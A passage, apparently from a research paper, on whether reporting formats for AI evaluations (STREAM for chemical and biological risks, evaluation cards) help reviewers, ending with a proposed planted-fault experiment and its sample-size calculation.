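No controlled study seems to have tested whether any of these proposals helps reviewers judge better. Experts did help shape several of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* drew on consultations with 23 experts, and Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, some of whom praised the cards, including one who said they save a huge amount of time, but the cards' usability has yet to be studied systematically. Reed and colleagues tested STREAM by applying it to reports but did not test it with readers.

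Reviewers can like a report format and still miss faults in the reports. A direct test of a new format would give two groups of reviewers the same mixture of sound reports and reports with planted faults, one group in the usual format and the other in the new one. If the new format raised the share of faults found from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 judgements of faulty reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten reviewers per group, each judging ten faulty reports, would provide 100, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the researchers should recruit more reviewers.
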